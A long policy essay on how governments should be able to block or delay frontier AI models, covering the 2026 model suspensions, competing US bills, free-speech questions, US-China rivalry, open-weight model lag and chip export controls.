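On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first and were withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

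Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and involved algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

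A pause could make sense because cryptography takes a long time to replace, as the weak export keys of the 1990s showed. Until users switch to something safer, each new method of attack is another secret that a spy or careless employee could leak. The reported request would also have let some of the research continue.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two of the companies made such discoveries separately, which supports her argument. If a third does so in secret, a pause would leave defenders knowing less than the attacker about which systems to replace first.

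Her argument is stronger for research that identifies weak algorithms or builds better ones than for work that turns a known weakness into a practical attack. A narrower limit covering only work on attacks might have addressed much of the danger, although researchers sometimes need to build an attack to find out how serious a weakness is. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers the networks it protects is useful for spying on foreign ones as long as few people know about it.

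The June order offers little help in a case like this, because its 30-day period comes before a company releases a model to partners. By the time either company releases these models, the dangerous knowledge will already exist.

### What the interventions cost and what they achieved

The losses of access are fairly easy to measure in days:

| Who lost access | What they lost | How long |
|---|---|---|
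| Fable 5 users worldwide | A model they had been using for three days | About 19 days |
| Selected US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | About 14 days |
| Anthropic's partners abroad | Mythos 5 | At least 18 days |
| People waiting for GPT-5.6 | An earlier public launch | 13 days |

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most Fable 5 users could fall back on a slightly weaker one. Vetted defenders had more to lose, because two weeks was 4% to 8% of the 6-to-12-month head start Anthropic expected them to have. Those who still had the older Mythos Preview presumably lost less. Nobody has published an estimate of how many software repairs this delayed.

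If Fable 5 was also worth $60 billion a year more than the next best model, its absence cost users about $3.1 billion. Cutting the risk of a disaster that would kill a million people by just 1 in 4,200 would justify that cost. But the worry was hacking, where a very bad outcome might cause $100 billion in damage, so the suspension would have had to cut the risk by about 3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

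Blocking a technique that apparently added so little is unlikely to have done that. Taking Fable 5 offline kept anyone from finding a worse jailbreak in it, but it came back with much the same safeguards plus one improved filter, so the shutdown only postponed most of that danger. The more lasting gains were Anthropic's promise of earlier government testing and the work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Officials might have obtained both without a shutdown, though Anthropic had less reason to hurry before it lost its best product.

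The delay to GPT-5.6 looks easier to defend, because it was shorter and government experts used the time to test the model. The 13-day wait was well worth it if CAISI discovered a serious weakness and OpenAI fixed it, but it achieved very little for users if the tests only confirmed what OpenAI already knew.

Reviews under the August framework are even harder to judge. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part, so outsiders can't count the models officials held back or the safeguards they improved. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". He may well be right, but that description could fit a review that fixed a dangerous flaw or one that found nothing.

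## Who should be able to block a model, and under what rules?

The August framework is secret, and the government's strongest means of backing it up comes from an export law. Members of Congress have spent the second half of 2026 writing alternatives and had three major bills by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has passed. Democrats take control of Congress in January while Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

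People disagree about whether the government needs any new power. Some would rely on existing law, and others on voluntary promises and audits. Those who want a new power differ over whether officials should be able to halt a model in an emergency or developers should need approval before releasing one.

### Leaving the law as it is

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for years that governments should deal with harmful uses of AI under existing law instead of creating an agency to license the technology. Hacking and poisoning are already crimes, and the victims of a careless company can sue it. An agency that had to judge general-purpose models in advance would make many mistakes. In the earlier example, two thirds of the models that a fairly accurate test flagged were harmless. Licensing would also favor the largest developers, because they can afford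 the lawyers needed to get a license.

This approach offers little protection against a disaster that no company could pay for. It also leaves in place the power that the government used against Fable 5, and companies have unusually weak protections against that power. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, companies can normally ask a judge to review whether a federal agency acted reasonably on the evidence it had, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it can't challenge a decision just because they got the facts wrong, which was Anthropic's main complaint. So people who oppose licensing because officials make mistakes have a reason to want a new law, at least to limit the government's existing power.

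Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, provided it overrides state laws. Londono argues that a patchwork of state rules would be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

Londono was responding to Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. In October she published six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a guide for legislation and executive action. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the federal government's proposed role in testing. Details such as deadlines and appeals will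 depend on the bill that follows.

### Promises and inspectors

Trump prefers voluntary commitments and has called the September accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The main attraction of voluntary commitments is speed. Six companies promised audits on a single day, and companies can revise their controls as the technology changes without waiting for Congress.

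Senator Adam Schiff objects that a careful company can fall behind a careless one, so each has a reason to cut precautions even if all would rather be careful. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says oversight is also getting harder as models become more powerful. Her organisation wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups also asked for compulsory audits, along with binding safety standards written by the government.

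*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have federal agencies and the national laboratories sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. A team of federal examiners would work inside each leading developer, with full access to its models and buildings. The examiners would look only at national security and stay out of business decisions and content moderation.

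The proposal for resident AI examiners does not mention any power to stop a release. The idea comes from banking and nuclear power, but bank examiners have influence largely because their agency can restrict a bank's business or remove its managers. An AI examiner who found a serious danger just before a launch could warn the company and report the problem, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

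Australia is planning something similar. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a new regulator, compulsory evaluations and incident reports, and "significant penalties" for companies that don't comply. The duties the government announced in November don't include getting approval before releasing a model.

### A power to halt

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the clearest proposal for an emergency power, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A company would report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Homeland Security could then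 order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

The bill has some large gaps. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if training it cost over $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so unless officials treat every version of a product as one system, the bill would miss a model in its first months, when people know least about it.

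The Act also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and systems that a company hasn't offered to others. It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed that incident two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the Act.

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day. If more than a fifth of that came from the banned system, the company could ignore the order and still take in more from the system than it paid in fines.

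Anthropic's draft bill protects developers much more. Under the version that Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending it.

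The casualty and damage thresholds match California's and are low enough for a judge to consider a serious cyber risk. The word "near-term" could cause more trouble. An attacker might need a year to turn a model's advice into a pathogen, but would need the model only at the start. The developer's lawyers would argue that a danger a year away is not near-term.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, began with a similar definition. Its July text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the July bill, pointed out that the government could suspend a model's development or deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. Both can be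 right if the government steps in only after the developer has decided. Trahan's revision keeps a power to block but, as Hashim and colleagues note, sets no binding federal safety standards.

Trahan and Obernolte also had to decide how much power to leave to the states. They had started with a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill overrode fewer, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that states would lose some powers immediately, while the private auditors meant to take over would need years to get established. Trahan's revision lets states keep stronger rules. That change pleased safety advocates, but it may have driven away the bill's Republican sponsor, Obernolte, who has not formally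 joined the revision.

### Approval before release

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. The main argument for requiring approval is that the developer knows the most about its model and gains the most from releasing it, so it should have to show that the model is safe enough.

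The history of drug approval shows how much it can matter whether a regulator has to object to a product or approve it. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The law then allowed a new drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few of them were American. Congress then changed the law so that a new drug needed positive approval. By the 1970s, critics complained of a "drug lag", because useful medicines were reaching British patients years before American ones.

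The American AI Security Act resembles the drug law before thalidomide. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in November. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the invented model is worth $60 billion a year more than its predecessor, a 60-day delay would cost users about $9.9 billion, but the deadline would limit the delay. A cautious reviewer could still prolong it by declaring the application incomplete, as Kelsey did, so the law would need to define a complete application.

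The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, combines approval with an emergency power. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against government standards before the companies used them internally or sold them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use would help in cases like the cryptography discoveries, where the dangerous knowledge existed before any release.

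The draft also goes beyond individual models. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could make companies set and keep limits on how fast capabilities grow, and could require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic moved in the same direction on November 30, when he proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor, and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently.

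A power to control the pace of research serves a purpose if the danger comes from models that improve too fast for anyone to check. But it is much harder to limit by law than a power to block a single model, because a judge can review how a particular model performed in a test, while an official's view that the whole field is moving too fast is a forecast.

The emergency power in the SAFE draft would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Four new frontier models appeared during the eight-week biology trial in the summer of 2025. At that pace, about 39 more would appear during those 18 months.

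Approval also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier blueprint, warns that a requirement of this kind is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If CAISI spent its whole $10 million budget on reviewing 26 models a year, it would have about $385,000 for each, a fifth of the cost of the biology trial. Private testers could share the work, but that industry barely exists. The Institute points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent.

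The case for approval also depends on whether the government could still halt the model after its release. The case is strongest for the first open-weight model with a dangerous capability, and much weaker for a hosted model that is slightly better than the last. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a "power to stop" and the need for stronger safeguards before an irreversible release as separate gaps in British law.

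### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What would lead to a block | Who decides | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evidence that a model is dangerous | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Probably the regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | Regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet government standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | The developer before release, the Secretary in an emergency |
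| American AI Security Act | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | The NSA, within 30 to 60 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Department of Homeland Security | The department |
| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge in Washington | The Commerce Department |

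The last column matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is with a new model. If nobody can show whether a model is dangerous, the MONITOR Act would keep it off the market, while Anthropic's draft would allow its release.

The American AI Security Act has the clearest time limit. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" and a "targeted" emergency power, but doesn't say when an emergency order would end. A 14-day limit makes officials return with better evidence if they want to keep an order in place, rather than leaving the developer to persuade them to lift it.

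If a bill didn't provide for appeals, a developer could generally challenge a block under the Administrative Procedure Act, which would be an improvement on the export rules. But judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions and national security, so the developer would usually need to show that officials had been careless or had ignored evidence. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court before blocking a model. A hospital that relied on the blocked model might also be able to sue, but only if it knew why the model was no longer available.

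Some of the proposals would make more information public. Anthropic's draft would have developers publish safety plans and a report on each new model. The unsigned November framework would require its hazard levels to be published within six months. It would also help if officials had to publish a short statement of reasons whenever they blocked or cleared a model, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

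### June 2026 under three of the designs

Under the SAFE draft, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the June letter, could have halted Fable 5 himself. But he would have needed to find a serious and immediate danger in a jailbreak that had turned up minor, known flaws. The order would have applied to the model rather than to users based on their nationality. Government evaluators already working at Anthropic could have repeated Amazon's tests that afternoon. Fable 5 would most likely have been halted for a few days or not at all. Mythos 5 would probably have stayed available to vetted users unless officials had evidence that a China-linked group had gained access.

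Anthropic's draft would have made a halt much harder to get. A judge would have asked how the jailbreak created a near-term risk of $1 billion in damage, and the tests on weaker models would have given Anthropic a strong answer. Fable 5 would probably have stayed online. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, usually for no more than 14 days, so the government could have asked for a short pause while it checked. The government would have had a better argument about Mythos 5 if it had been willing to show the judge its intelligence in private. A judge would almost certainly have refused to halt GPT-5.6, which had not produced a complete attack by itself, and OpenAI could have launched it on its own schedule.

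That result shows a weakness in the draft as well as a strength. Anthropic had much better access to the evidence than officials did. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, the model would have stayed online while they tried to prove it.

Licensing does little about a flaw that testers miss. Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before launching Fable 5 on June 9. The regulator would probably have approved the model, because its safeguards had held up well in testing before the launch. Three days later, after Amazon's report, the regulator would have had to consider withdrawing that approval, and the two sides would have had much the same argument.

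The American AI Security Act would have made more difference to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's 13-day wait would have been a legal requirement instead of a request with an implied threat behind it. OpenAI launched on July 9, but if the Act's 30-day clock had started with the limited preview on June 26, the NSA could have taken until July 26, or until August 25 with the extension.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

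Anthropic's draft raises suspicion because a company that helps write the rules can write them to suit itself. Many people worry that large developers will support expensive duties that their smaller rivals can't afford. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million in annual revenue and half from one with $10 million.

Anthropic's proposal largely avoids that problem. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind it covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act also bases its heavier duties on spending (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A published threshold lets a start-up see at once whether the rules apply to it. The weakness is that a small company can also release a dangerous model,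 perhaps by building on someone else's.

The suspicion of self-interest fits other parts of Anthropic's draft better. After three weeks of conflict with the government in June, the company had good reason to want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power over it. A high standard of proof and a ban on action by other agencies would protect Anthropic's products as well as everyone else's. The idea may still be sound, since a judge would also protect companies that had no part in writing the bill. But Congress should get the standard of proof from someone the bill wouldn't regulate.

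Officials can also abuse a blocking power by punishing a critic or sparing a friend. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic made this fear credible in June, though officials' later treatment of OpenAI suggests that they were worried about the capability itself. Published thresholds would help, because officials would have to explain why they blocked one model but not a similar one. Judicial review would help a company willing to sue.

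Many companies would be unwilling to challenge an unfair block in court. A developer that releases a model every few months needs the regulator's goodwill for the next one, and it may accept an unfair delay to keep it. Officials can also retaliate through contracts unrelated to the licence. Courts are also much better at catching unfair blocks than unfair approvals, because when officials approve a friend's dangerous model, no company has been refused anything and the people at risk don't know about the danger. If regulators published their reasons for approvals, rivals and researchers could at least compare them.

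An expiry date on an order blocking a model limits how long a bad order can last if nobody challenges it, but it works less well once renewal becomes a habit. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979. Allowing only a judge to renew an order would be a stronger safeguard than letting the official who signed it do so.

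Secrecy makes all of these problems harder to see. An outside auditor can check a secret test without revealing the questions, but Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the security clearances to replace government reviewers. Congress could give some auditors clearances, but those auditors would depend on the government for access, just as a company's auditors depend on the company for their fees, and they couldn't tell the public exactly what they had found. Many secrets about software flaws stop mattering once users install the fixes, so a law could require agencies to publish the full record of a decision after a year unless they could show that publishing it would still be dangerous. This would work badly for biology, where some details may stay dangerous for decades.

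The US Atomic Energy Commission shows the risk of having one agency both promote and regulate a technology. From 1954 it had to encourage civilian nuclear power and also license the reactors. In the early 1970s, hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the safety rules it was defending. Congress voted to abolish the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975, and another agency took over research and development.

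The three main bills would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to help American business. CAISI already both tests models and defends American companies against foreign rules. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA the same conflict between defence and spying that it has over cryptography.

A separate commission whose members serve fixed terms would remove some of that pressure, but it could become too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs, weak demand and the Three Mile Island accident explain much of that, but a body responsible only for safety is also blamed for accidents and not for lost electricity generation. In 2024 Congress told the commission to update its mission so that licensing wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI regulator could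 have a similar duty from the start, and could publish an estimate of the benefits users lost because of each delay.

### Are model weights speech?

A licensing law might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must either allow a film or go to court promptly and prove its case, and that the court must decide quickly. Anthropic's draft roughly follows that pattern, while the MONITOR Act puts the burden on the developer.

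Those protections apply only if releasing a model counts as speech, and court rulings on computer code are mixed. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein could publish an encryption program without an export licence, partly because the licensing rules lacked firm deadlines and review by judges. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did.

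Model weights look more like the DVD program. Nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers, as other mathematicians could by reading Bernstein's code. But researchers do study and alter weights and share the results, so a developer could argue that publishing weights is part of a scientific conversation. The free-speech objection to blocking a hosted model is weaker, because the developer is selling a service and can still publish whatever it likes about how the model works.

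A law would probably be safest if it depended on something a model does, such as breaking into computers by itself. Biology is harder because much of the danger is information the model would give to a person, and stopping people from getting information is closer to censorship. Biology is also the field where blocking an open-weight model could prevent the most harm.

Courts have occasionally blocked the publication of dangerous technical information. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, because the possible harm was so grave. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material.

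Congress could adapt the film rule to open-weight models. Government testers would get a fixed period with a model before its release. To delay the release further, the government would have to persuade a judge. The judge would need classified evidence and independent technical advice, and might still make the wrong decision.

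## How does rivalry with other countries change the balance?

An American law can stop an American company from releasing a model, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a similar one a few months later. Opponents of restrictions build an argument on this:

- Rival countries will not hold back.
- Being ahead in AI makes a country more secure.
- Restrictions on a country's own developers cost it that lead.
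- Restrictions therefore make the country less secure.

The argument comes back whenever a strong Chinese model appears. After the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said such models could make the government question whether to slow Anthropic and OpenAI with reviews, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Kimi K3* that many people who make this argument simply oppose regulation, and that some also want to sell China the chips to build better models, though they could be right whatever their motives.

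### Will rivals hold back?

China made its lead in open-weight models explicit state policy in July, according to the Atlantic Council. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

China has shown some signs of restraint. In August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is far too short for the world to repair its software, but the company evidently saw the danger as partly its own problem. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Beijing has also looked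 at restricting foreigners' access to China's leading models.

Rivals' progress also depends partly on what American companies release. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to distillation by Chinese developers, and the White House alleges that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3 (Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*). Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. If the White House is even partly right, restricting a model to vetted users also slows rivals. The effect is weaker if only one or two companies do it. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta when Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy.

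The effect of rivalry also depends on which catastrophe officials fear. A criminal needs only one capable model, so American restraint does little to prevent misuse once an equivalent is free to download. Restraint still helps against loss of control, because a country that declines to run a system it can't control avoids its own accident whatever its rivals do, although a rival's accident could still harm it.

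### Does being ahead make a country more secure?

When a country leads in AI, its defenders get the best tools first, and its intelligence agencies learn early what an enemy will soon be able to do. But a lead doesn't protect a country from its own accidents, and trying to keep the lead can make those accidents more likely.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a simple version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Teams compete to build a powerful AI, and every bit of effort a team puts into safety slows it down by the same amount. Safety runs from 0, where disaster is certain if that team wins, to 1, where there is no danger. "Enmity" also runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster itself. The team in second place will cut its own safety to overtake the leader only if that is a better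 gamble than letting the leader win. With two teams that know each other's strength, the most safety the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1, is:

*safety = lead ÷ enmity*

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is complete, the leader can set safety at only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts this chance to 60%.

No one should take those percentages literally, since real governments don't know exactly how far ahead they are and can also agree to stop. But the model supports the race argument's claim that a lead gives a country room to be careful. It also shows why the argument doesn't justify rejecting every precaution, since a leader that never slows down for fear of losing its lead gets none of the safety that the lead made possible.

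### How much lead is there to lose?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared open-weight and closed models on a broad index of capabilities. The best open-weight model on December 3 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first public closed model to reach the same score, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

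The gap is wider in hacking. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on its page *Open-weight models*. Chinese developers can be closer on particular tasks. In a test of attacks on Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, announced four months earlier, succeeded in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

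Public tests may make trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public, but by eight to ten months where they were secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

A 30-day review before release would take little from the country's research lead, which Raschka put at 93 days, because the developer's researchers keep working while officials test the finished model. The company would lose sales, and users would get the model a month later. A wait before a company may use a new model to build the next one, like the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei has suggested, would cut into the lead directly and could use up nearly all of it on Raschka's measure. The true lead is probably longer, because he could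 compare only public models and the laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released.

So the race argument is weak against a short review and fairly strong against a long pause that only one country observes.

### What defenders have to finish in time

When a government restricts a closed model with dangerous hacking skills, it gains roughly as much time as an open model takes to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as preparation time for defenders who have the closed model. Whether the restriction was worth its drawbacks depends on what defensive work they finish in that time.

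Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day and the software's maintainers take the customary 90 days to fix it. If an equivalent open model arrives after 93 days, users have three days to install the fix. If it arrives after six and a half months, they have about three and a half months. A large company can manage that, but many hospitals and water utilities can't.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. It did this for six releases of the browser. A defender is therefore still exposed after the maintainer writes the fix, and may be in more danger for the next few days than before.

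Open models catch up with the frontier in stages. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so it can't run on a laptop, but a criminal group could rent the hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within about a year. Attacks can also be cheaper with open models. AISI estimated that a long attempt on one of its practice networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

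The hypothetical model worth $60 billion a year more than its predecessor allows a rough estimate of a restriction's value. Keeping it from the public for six and a half months costs users $32.5 billion. If attackers with an equivalent open model would otherwise do $200 billion of damage, defenders have to prevent about a sixth of it to justify the delay. That seems achievable if they concentrate on browsers and operating systems, which attackers use most, but hopeless if repairs go as slowly as the public register of Glasswing flaws suggests, with 4% marked as fixed. If officials restrict only the writing of attack code, and this costs users a tenth as much, preventing 1.6% of the damage is enough.

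In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had made it pointless to debate who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos model. He is right that no restriction of this kind can last. But a half-year delay is long enough to fix and update the most widely used programs, so the debate still matters for a government that uses the time to do so.

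In biology, a few months is too short to prepare a defence. A government could use the time to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, but if it does nothing, the restriction only postpones the danger.

### Chip controls

A government can also try to lengthen the lead by slowing its rivals. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies then rented the same chips in other countries, and how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

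A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company from China, or from one of about twenty other restricted countries, more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. At 40% efficiency, that many chips would take over ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in President Biden's old threshold for a frontier model, so the rule does not affect ordinary business users and university laboratories. It also exempts the systems that recommend products and videos, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

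The rule has a weak legal basis. The department used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it supported a bill to give itself authority over such rentals, which suggests it thought it lacked that authority (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). It now says renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

Early reports suggest that the controls are having an effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, and it has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. If each new flagship arrived 64 days behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and then fell further behind until the next one, Moonshot's average lag would rise from about five months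 to about eight. Defenders would gain about three months, provided that no other open-weight developer released comparable models sooner.

Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late, but it was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation affects updates to existing models sooner, while the chip rule will matter more for large new ones. It's too early to separate the two effects. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, so much of the rule's effect is still to come.

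The controls could also undermine their own effect over time. Chinese developers have learned to do more with fewer chips, and The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes industry figures who expect the new rule to speed up the move to Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be a critical year for seeing whether Huawei's chips can sustain long training runs.

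Chip controls meant to slow China may also have encouraged its companies to publish their models' weights, which matters for catastrophic risk because it is the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explained in 2025 that Chinese companies short of chips had a reason to publish their weights, because American hosting companies could then run the models for them.

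American companies lose sales too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in one quarter of 2025 when Washington required a licence for its H20 chip, and forecast about $8 billion of lost sales for the next quarter. The White House let those sales resume within months. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries.

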